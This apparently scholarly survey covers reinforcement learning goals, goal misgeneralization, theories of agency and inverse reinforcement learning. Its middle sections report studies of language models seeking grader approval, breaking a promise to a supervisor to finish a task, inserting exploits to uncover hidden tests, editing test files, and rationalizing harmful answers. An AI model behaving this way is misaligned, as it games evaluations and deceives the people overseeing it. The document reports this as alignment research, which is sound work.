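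Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on neural networks. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, which covered 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps. They then tested the agent with the coin placed at random. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents became much better at pursuing the coin. The researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward.

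*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. An agent trained only with coins at the end of the level scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it had apparently been hitting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have. In Shah and colleagues' runs, scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere.

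The agent might have learned to head for the wall beside the coin rather than simply to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. Its critic, however, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin did not discernibly change the critic's estimates. The same reward had trained the actor to go right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin.

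The agent's choice was even more arbitrary in a maze experiment from the same study. After learning to reach a yellow diagonal line, the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in the reward had specified whether colour or shape mattered.

The most telling case for Turner's argument comes from Shah and colleagues, because their agent could observe its past rewards. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, was penalised repeatedly and did far worse than a random policy, although a system that sought reward would have had good reason to stop.

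These experiments involve small networks with no knowledge of language or of their own training. Shah and colleagues also point out that many of their examples were designed to show the failure, so the examples give little idea of how common it is. A different learning method can also change the result. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin after further training in levels where the coin had been moved, without any reward information from those levels.

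### Do language models pursue the grader?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code or another model that rates its answers. A model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues what the developer intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to do this, because models sometimes recognize the test and choose whatever they think the testers want to see.

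Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed a model's beliefs by further training. They wrote thousands of artificial memos, articles and transcripts that treated some claim as fact, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. In the other, the preferences were swapped. The difference in how often the two copies used double quotation marks measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because of a problem in earlier trials. There, a model trained to please the leadership was trained on documents saying only that European law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style.

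To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tests the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

They then measured four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on the model grew during training, while the relative influence of other authorities changed much less. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

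| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 9% result comes closest to Turner's test. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the chance to finish the task, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. But an honest system would also keep its promise. The evidence for grader-seeking is the contrast with the 87% result, which shows that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

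The trend might instead arise because later checkpoints absorb documents better, or because they reason for longer and so recall the documents more often. Højmark and colleagues examined both possibilities and judged that neither accounts for the trend. Conflicts between other authorities showed no comparable rise, which supports their judgement. Still, the evidence comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, and the extra training may have changed the models in other ways. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means, for example to avoid being modified. And a model that follows its grader's preferences has not necessarily tried to tamper with the reward signal, which is the extreme form of what Turner had in mind.

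Some evidence from models' internal activity supports the view that they represent graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In another model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. So although a policy-gradient update does not need a representation of reward, training can produce a system that has something similar and uses it. Models sometimes also target the grader openly. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information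 about a task's hidden tests.

Behaviour that looks like reward-seeking can have a simpler cause. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model outputs both an answer and a grade for it between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. A grade of 1 therefore earns the maximum reward even when the answer is nonsense, and the grades did become inflated. The update rule predicts this even for a model with no concept of reward, because it reinforces outputs that contain a high grade more than outputs that contain a low one, much as it reinforced the step towards the cheese in cell 2.

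### How reward hacking generalizes

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, such as editing the tests that check a program. It differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the system earns little of it in a new situation. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that ordinary task rewards can reinforce breaking stated requirements even while the model does more genuine work, so reward hacking can arise without a malicious trainer.

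A model that has learned to edit tests may have learned only that trick, or it may have become more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained on coding tasks where editing the test files earned reward. On one coding-style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the Redwood-trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the increase. The size of the effect varies a great deal between models, though.

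In other results, hacking spreads unevenly across tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained both this model and the original on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. On one set of test problems that could be passed only by cheating, the original's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained model also learned to hack such problems. But it still hacked less than the original on short writing tasks with exploitable scoring, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", so the coding reward had not fully undone what it had learned about other tasks.

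In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded answers to harmful requests phrased as maths problems. After 120 training steps, the models with the constitution gave harmful answers about as often as the original. In 92% of these answers, the models claimed in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but the gap suggests that similar behaviour under the same training can come from quite different processes.

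The text a model reads while it learns to hack can matter as much as the reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes models that became more misaligned on other tests after learning to hack in a simple training environment, with results averaged over four or five runs per setting. The effect was smaller with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable or even requested. The reward for hacking stays the same, but the hack no longer conflicts with the instructions. Artificial documents meant to give the same protection failed, although behavioural tests suggested that the model had absorbed the belief in them. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the reward function alone.

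### What the training reward reveals

The training reward rules out some goals. If a mouse has trained until it earns nearly the maximum, its goal cannot be to reach cell 0 or to stay in the middle of the corridor, because either would have earned nothing. The reward also predicts behaviour well in situations that closely resemble training. But the goal could still be anything that regularly accompanied the reward, which for the mouse includes the cheese, the right-hand end and the reward signal itself. Choosing among these also requires knowing which situations came up in training and what the system could already recognize when training began. In CoinRun, changing 2% of the training levels made a large difference.

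Identifying the system's goal also takes tests in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. Moving the cheese to cell 0 distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that goes right, but if the cheese still earns the reward, the test cannot distinguish wanting cheese from wanting reward. To do that, the observer would have to put the cheese at one end, give the reward at the other, and make sure the mouse knew about both. Similarly, recovering a language model's training reward from its outputs doesn't determine its goal, since a model that follows its grader and a model that does what its developers intended could have trained on the same reward.

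## Is a reinforcement learner an agent?

In a Markov decision process, "the agent" is whatever picks the actions. A mouse that moves at random in every cell has a policy, so it counts as an agent just as a skilled planner does. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan complain that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process and its variants, but none of an agent. Q-learning is not such a model, because it is only one of many procedures an agent might run. Whether a reinforcement learner is an agent in any fuller sense needs a separate argument, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin has offered two.

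### Learning what an action leads to

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for the line between the simplest agents and things that are not agents. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. For Dretske, these three conditions make the pecking an action. Because the theory requires learning, it excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

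Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training linked that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback after each output is the correct answer, and the output has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner gets only a number and a new state, and the new state depends partly on what it just did. To do well, it must learn which actions lead to good states. The mouse earns nothing by stepping right from cell 2, and Q-learning raises the value of that step only because it leads to cell 3. Butlin's argument runs as follows:

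1. An agent produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of learning.
2. The learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about which inputs follow which outputs must influence it, and its function must be to promote some form of feedback over whole episodes.
3. Reinforcement learning satisfies both conditions, while supervised learning satisfies only the first.
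4. So reinforcement learners are agents, and systems trained only by supervised learning are not.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Butlin supports by showing how it classifies cases. Neither a robot programmed to run one particular maze nor a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is an agent. The robot behaves instrumentally but has learned nothing, while the program has learned something but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A planner whose programmer supplied the model isn't an agent either, so the planning mouse qualifies only if it learned its own map of the corridor. Monte Carlo methods do qualify because, although they keep no record of which state follows which, the returns they average depend on where each action led.

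Oddly, the premise also implies that the same program in the same corridor would no longer be an agent if its discount factor were 0, because Q-learning would then ignore everything after the next reward.

Butlin's most contested case is a network trained by supervised learning on the pairs "cell 1, right", "cell 2, right" and "cell 3, right". It ends up with the same policy as the mouse that learned by trial and error, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. Instrumental value explains why the answers in the training data were correct, but the network's own learning was not sensitive to that value. He accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would also not be an agent at first. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, allow by contrast that a physical duplicate of a creature would have all its abilities. They are clearly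 right for the purpose of predicting behaviour, since the original and the duplicate do the same things. But Butlin needs the system's history to say what counts as success for it.

A language model trained only to predict text is not an agent by Butlin's test, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. Reinforcement learning on whole responses changes this, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input and the score depends on the full sequence.

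### The worthless cheese

Butlin (2023) adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that some reinforcement learners can act for reasons. Dung summarizes the argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. A system acts for reasons if it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on the basis of those facts. A learner that searches forward with a model represents which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are, and uses this information to choose. The planning mouse therefore steps right because that leads to the cheese. The mouse with stored values has the number 0.9 for the same step, but no record of what the number is based on.

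Animal psychologists have a test for this kind of difference. As *Place vs. Response Learning* describes, researchers in the 1980s began to train animals to work for food and then make the food worthless, most often by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animals ill. An animal that keeps working for the food is acting out of habit, and one that stops is goal-directed. Researchers can also devalue the food by feeding the animal until it is full. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice were given either the flavour they had been earning or a different one for 45 minutes. After limited training, they pressed the lever less when they had filled up on the flavour they earned.

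The test gives no feedback, so that the animal can't learn anything new during it. In the corridor, the experimenter would feed the mouse the sickening cheese somewhere else, then return the mouse to cell 2. The planner's recomputed values are all 0, so it immediately loses its preference for going right. The model-free mouse keeps its old values, as it did when the cheese moved, and without feedback it will go right every time.

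If the model-free mouse learns from the worthless cheese with a learning rate of 0.5, its first trip again lowers only Q(3, right). On the next run it reaches cell 3 and turns back, because its estimate for going left is now higher. It then moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 as its estimates fall, and first chooses left in cell 2 on its fourth visit to that cell.

To pass the test, a planner needs a model that stores the value of cheese separately from the cheese's location. A planner that had recorded only "arriving in cell 4 is worth 1" would not connect the sickening cheese with cell 4, and would keep walking right. A model-free mouse could also pass a version of the test that uses fullness, if its state included how full it was and it had trained both hungry and full, because it would then have separate stored values for each condition. The test is therefore good evidence about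 how a system chooses, but passing it doesn't prove that the system searches forward.

Researchers later designed separate tests of model-based choice, and some suggested that these measure the same thing as the devaluation test. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) observed in *Devaluation and sequential decisions* that nobody had directly checked. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) then reported a link between model-based learning and resistance to habits in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats adapt when the outcome loses its value, while overtrained rats keep following the old path. If Butlin is right about reasons, a rat can act for reasons in its first weeks in a maze and later stop doing so. Habits are harder to produce in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals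 and Habits* reports five failed attempts to create them through extensive training.

Dung accepts that forward search makes a system goal-directed in a demanding sense but denies that this amounts to acting for reasons. The human brain also predicts the results of movements, using motor representations that the person can neither reflect on nor consciously experience, and it would be strange to call those predictions the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs, which it can revise on new evidence and combine flexibly with different motives, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a simpler system could qualify in some other way. Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by intentional action, so he and Dung disagree more about what to call the planning mouse's behavior than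 about the behavior itself.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter condition for agency itself. It identifies agency's essential property as the ability to model what would follow from different actions. The mouse with stored values would then not be an agent, although it passes Butlin's test for minimal agency.

### When learning stops

Developers often train a system until it performs well enough and then freeze its policy, after which it can no longer learn. Butlin prefers to start from actions, and he counts an output as an action if the right kind of learning helped to produce it. On this account, a program that begins by moving at random becomes an agent gradually and remains one after its developers freeze it. He also considers defining agents by their capacity to learn, which would count an untrained program as an agent but exclude a champion program whose policy is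 frozen.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer's account of abilities makes the frozen policy harder to classify. A dog has to practise sitting on command and loses the ability if it stops practising, whereas a vase is fragile without any practice. A frozen policy is acquired through practice, like the dog's ability, but lasts without it, like the vase's fragility. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that reinforcement learners can have agent-based abilities while rule-based logic systems can't, but they place the abilities of truly intelligent artificial systems in a third, "blended" category. Freezing also prevents a learner from correcting outdated values, so a mouse whose stored values were frozen would keep walking to the worthless cheese indefinitely.

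### Whose standard is the reward?

A critic can object that a reinforcement learner has no standard of its own, because the reward comes from its designer. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) develops this objection from enactivism, which explains minds through the way living things maintain themselves. An organism's standard, by contrast, comes from its own need to maintain itself, which makes some things good or bad for it. The paper concedes that reinforcement learning captures part of what matters, because evaluation is built into the learner's continuing interaction with its environment.

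Butlin replies by comparing learning to natural selection. On a mainstream view, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. This function sets a standard that a heart can fail to meet, even though the standard doesn't come from the heart itself. Learning resembles selection in that it keeps some features of a system and changes others because of their effects. But a thing can persist because of its effects without having a function, as when a gas leak persists because it poisons anyone who tries to fix it. Butlin therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in singling out natural selection and learning from feedback, which can build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes. When the learning tracks how outputs affect later inputs and rewards, the resulting standard applies to the whole system's behaviour over an episode,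 and Butlin calls such a standard a goal.

This sense of *goal* differs from the one used to predict behaviour. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed to achieve its goal in Butlin's sense, although "run to the right-hand end" better predicted what it would do next.

The reply shows that a system can be subject to a standard it didn't choose, but not that the system has any stake in meeting it. A living mouse that never finds food dies, while a simulated mouse scores 0 and starts another run. Anyone who thinks agency requires such a stake will reject simulated learners however well they plan. But this requirement seems too strict as a test of whether something pursues a goal, since people pursue many things that do nothing to keep them alive.

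### Where the agent ends

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice the observer makes. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the world. For the mouse, an observer could draw the boundary around the whole animal or leave its table of action values outside. The agent learns if the table is inside the boundary, but otherwise it is a fixed device that compares two numbers.

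An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. Abel and colleagues point out that formal methods for finding the source depend on which variables the observer puts into a causal model, and that with another reasonable choice of variables, these methods may no longer identify an agent.

An agent must have a goal, but nearly everything can be described as having one. For example, one could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. To separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, an observer needs another principle, such as Daniel Dennett's test of whether it is useful to treat the system as having goals.

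Finally, the agent must adapt its behaviour to its inputs. A frozen policy that turns towards the smell of cheese gives different outputs for different smells, so it adapts. But it always gives the same output for the same smell, so an observer with a stricter standard can call it fixed. The two sides in the dispute over frozen policies may be using different frames.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which requires all four properties, also depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. They argue convincingly that the observer has to make these choices, but less convincingly that the choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but an object's speed within a given frame is a matter of fact. Some frames may also predict behaviour better than others, which Abel and colleagues suggest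 as one way to select them. Dung likewise holds that treating a system as having goals picks out objective patterns in its behaviour. Butlin's contrast also holds under any ordinary choice of boundary, because no such choice makes AlexNet's label affect which training picture comes next.

### Agency in several dimensions

Dung describes a system by its position on five dimensions instead of drawing a single line between agents and other things, so one system can be more of an agent in some respects and less in others. The table applies his criteria to two simulated mice. One learned its action values by trial and error, and the other never learns and plans with a map its programmer supplied.

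| Dimension | What raises it | Mouse with learned values | Planner with a supplied map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances; choosing by the value of outcomes | Low | High |
| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt; relying on learning more than built-in knowledge | Higher | Minimal |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Low, because the corridor is virtual | Low, for the same reason |
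| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value; longer plans | Minimal | None, because it learned nothing |
| Intentionality | Beliefs, and the ability to reflect on reasons | None | None |

The planner scores lowest on the planning dimension because Dung, like Butlin, counts sensitivity to instrumental value only if the system learned it. This result sounds strange, but it shows why a single scale would be misleading. The planner responds better to changes in the cheese's value, while the learner's behavior depends less on what its programmer built in.

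The dimensions also make some changes easier to describe. Dung rates language models as having no efficacy when they only produce text for people to act on. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the successors of the first chatbots browse the web and run code. Connecting a model to such tools raises its efficacy even if its parameters stay the same, so its profile depends partly on its surroundings. Dung also suggests that interpreting reinforcement learning systems as having the goal of maximizing reward can be useful, but that interpretation predicted the wrong behaviour for the CoinRun agent.

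### Agents as predictors

All these accounts treat goals and beliefs as different kinds of thing. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes both in terms of probability. Levine sets it beside the more familiar picture of an agent that maximizes utility. In both pictures, the agent has a model of a partially observable world and updates its beliefs as observations arrive. The utility maximizer updates them exactly, by Bayes's rule, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The active predictor settles for the closest belief within some manageable set, because exact updating is too costly in a large world. In place of a utility function it has a goal distribution g, which gives a probability to each observation according to how much the agent would like to receive it. It chooses a policy π with a low expected free energy:

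F(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at step t and zₜ is the hidden state of the world. The first sum measures how surprising the expected observations would be to someone who expected to get what the agent wants. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Its goal is a prediction that it acts to make true, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

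The logarithm of g serves as utility, which makes it easy to translate between the two pictures. If we count only what the mouse finds at the end of a run, a reward of 1 for cheese and 0 for an empty cell becomes a goal distribution of about 73% cheese and 27% empty cell, because the natural logarithms of those probabilities differ by 1, just as the rewards do. "Always right" has an expected surprise of 0.31 and "always left" 1.31, so the mouse goes right, as before.

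The second sum, which the utility maximizer lacks, measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from each observation. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, and the mouse can smell which end only from cell 1. For the active predictor, the smell is worth log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the mouse does with the information. A utility maximizer in cell 2 also steps left, but it has to plan further ahead to find that this is better. Smelling first and then walking to the end with the cheese gives an expected return of 0.81, against 0.45 for walking straight to cell 4. The active predictor values information directly, which substitutes for this planning and takes less computation.

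Critics object that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room. This would follow if the agent measured surprise against its predictions. The standard replies are that the agent measures surprise against its goal distribution, and that it also values information.

Active inference describes what an agent does but not which systems are agents. Any bounded utility over observations can be turned into a goal distribution, so a reinforcement learner can often be described as an active predictor, and a thermostat can be given a goal distribution too. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, bases a definition of agency on the theory but concedes that its formal grounds are weak.

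### Moral responsibility

A reinforcement learner may count as a moral agent without being open to blame. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) adopts a definition from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, on which a moral agent need only be capable of actions that can be judged morally, and finds reinforcement learners well placed to qualify. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada requires more than this for responsibility and concludes that no reinforcement learner can be truly responsible. A designer or evolution fixes the reward function in advance. If it favours cheese over grapes, the agent can choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement in learning. An agent with a bad reward function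 therefore can't knowingly and competently do good, so blaming it is inappropriate. Sripada also responds to several attempts to avoid this conclusion. Adding randomness only makes the agent less predictable, and a higher-order reward function for choosing the first one would itself have to be fixed in advance. If people are reinforcement learners, which Sripada treats as an open question, they aren't truly responsible either.

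The argument assumes that the reward function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake, and the goal misgeneralization experiments cast doubt on this for trained networks. Sripada could answer that a system doesn't choose the training that shaped its policy, whatever the policy pursues. But that answer relies on a premise from an older argument by Galen Strawson, that people are responsible for an action only if they are responsible for the preferences behind it. Sripada wanted a case against responsibility that didn't depend on that premise.

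## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Suppose an observer watches the mouse step right from cell 2, then right again from cell 3, and wants to know what it is after. What those steps reveal depends on the layout of the corridor and on how reliably the mouse acts on its goals. Every method of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore needs four inputs:

- Behaviour, which may be a complete policy or a finite number of recorded runs.
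- A model of the environment, meaning the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and usually the discount factor.
- A behavioural model, which links a reward function to the policy of an agent that has it.
- A set of candidate rewards, such as all possible tables of numbers, weighted sums of a few features, or everything a neural network can compute.

Some inverse reinforcement learning methods return a single reward function, and others return a probability for each candidate. Many also produce a policy that imitates the observed behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that an observer can sometimes infer a reward without knowing the transition probabilities or the discount factor, but generally has to know the states and actions.

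### Three behavioural models

Most IRL methods use one of three behavioural models. The simplest assumes that the agent is optimal and takes only actions with the highest action value Q. If the cheese is at cell 4, an optimal mouse goes right in every cell, and a single step left would prove that it has a different goal. Real agents make mistakes, so this model is often too strict.

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action some of the time, but favours those with higher values:

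π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s, and β sets how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the mouse goes left or right with equal probability in every cell, and as β grows its behaviour approaches the optimal policy. At β = 5 it goes right 98% of the time in cell 1, but only 72% of the time in cell 3, next to the cheese. This is because a wrong step lowers the return by 0.81 in cell 1 and only 0.19 in cell 3.

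The maximum causal entropy (MCE) model gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step, the agent collects its reward plus α times the entropy of its choice. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and log 2, or about 0.69, when it tosses a fair coin between two. The values that include this bonus obey a softened Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

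V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

The second line replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth function that always lies slightly above it. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Soft value iteration applies these equations repeatedly, starting from values of 0. With α = 0.2, which matches β = 5, the first sweep gives cells 1, 2 and 3 values of 0.14, 0.14 and 1.00. After about twenty sweeps, the values settle at 1.00, 1.11 and 1.14. The table shows how often each kind of mouse steps right.

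| Cell | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational, β = 5 | Maximum causal entropy, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 100% | 70% | 65% |
| 3 | 100% | 72% | 50% |

In cell 3, the MCE mouse is as likely to walk away from the cheese as to eat it. Going back to cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1.00, because the mouse can still eat later and collects more bonuses in the meantime. In cell 1, the MCE mouse is more careful than the Boltzmann-rational mouse, because a wrong step there also ends the bonuses.

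*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets randomness as error in the Boltzmann model and as part of what the agent optimizes in the MCE model. Skalse and Abate defend the MCE model with the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who knows that she might miss a connection may prefer the direct train, and the MCE model roughly captures this because its values allow for future randomness. A Boltzmann-rational traveller makes mistakes but rates each route as if she would make none later. The example is reasonable, but the bonus can also produce behaviour that isn't cautious, as with the mouse that dawdles beside its food.

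Economists use almost the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice. In both noisy models, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so neither model fits an agent with a systematic bias.

### Linear inequalities and the margin rule

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the assumption that the agent is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the observed policy π is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

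(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the rewards of the states, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy, P_a holds those for taking action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the values of the states under the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

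For the corridor, let x be the reward for arriving at cell 0 and y the reward for arriving at cell 4, with all other rewards 0. If the mouse always goes right, cells 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0.81y, 0.9y and y. In cell 1, a step left would give a reward of x, so going right is optimal only if x ≤ 0.81y. In cells 2 and 3, a step left only delays y, so y must not be negative. The original reward, x = 0 and y = 1, meets both conditions. So do x = 0.8 with y = 1, and x = y = 0, which makes every policy optimal.

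To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell look for a reward that makes the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they maximize the gap between the observed action and the next best one, limit the size of any reward, and subtract a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are 0 in most states. Because the objective and the conditions are linear, linear programming can solve the problem quickly.

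In the corridor, the gaps in the three cells add up to 1.171y − x. If no reward may exceed 1 in size and there is no penalty, the best solution is y = 1 and x = −1, which describes a mouse that likes the cheese and dislikes cell 0 equally. With λ between 1 and 1.17, the rule gives x = 0 and y = 1, the reward the mouse had. With a larger λ, both rewards are 0. So the rule finds the right answer only within a narrow range of λ, and the observer cannot work out from the mouse's behaviour that λ should be in that range.

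### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set an easier target. They look for a policy that earns as much as the expert does under the expert's own reward, even if nobody ever finds out what that reward is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s) of known features φ, such as which lane a car is in and how far away the next car is. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

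μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The value of a policy is then w · μ(π). If two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same value under every possible w, including the expert's unknown one. The algorithm therefore searches for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
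3. If that margin is below a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The two features here are arrival at cell 0 and arrival at cell 4, and the mouse starts in cell 2. The expert, who always goes right, has feature expectations of 0 and 0.9. A coin-tossing mouse has 0.38 for each. If the algorithm starts from the coin-tosser, step 2 gives weights of −0.59 for cell 0 and 0.81 for cell 4. The best policy for these weights is to go right everywhere, which matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. It has found the correct policy using a reward that wrongly penalises cell 0. Abbeel and Ng accept such errors because their guarantee depends only on the feature expectations.

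"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tested its algorithm in a simulated car on a motorway. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that avoided collisions, one that hit as many cars as possible, and one that stayed in the middle lane and ignored other traffic. The algorithm reproduced every style, at least as judged by watching it drive. The theory does not guarantee that the weights in the inferred reward will be meaningful, but most of them made sense. The weight on collisions was negative for the careful style, positive for the aggressive one, and close to 0 for the one that ignored traffic, which had a weight of 0.81 on the middle lane.

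### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves open which policy to choose when several match. If the expert makes mistakes, the match may also require a mixture of policies, and many mixtures will do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the expert's features and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the data do not supply. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

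P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) is the total of each feature along it, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72.

The observer then looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The average log-probability of those paths is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), where f̃ is the average feature total in the recordings. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the feature total that the model itself expects, so the gradient is

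observed features − expected features

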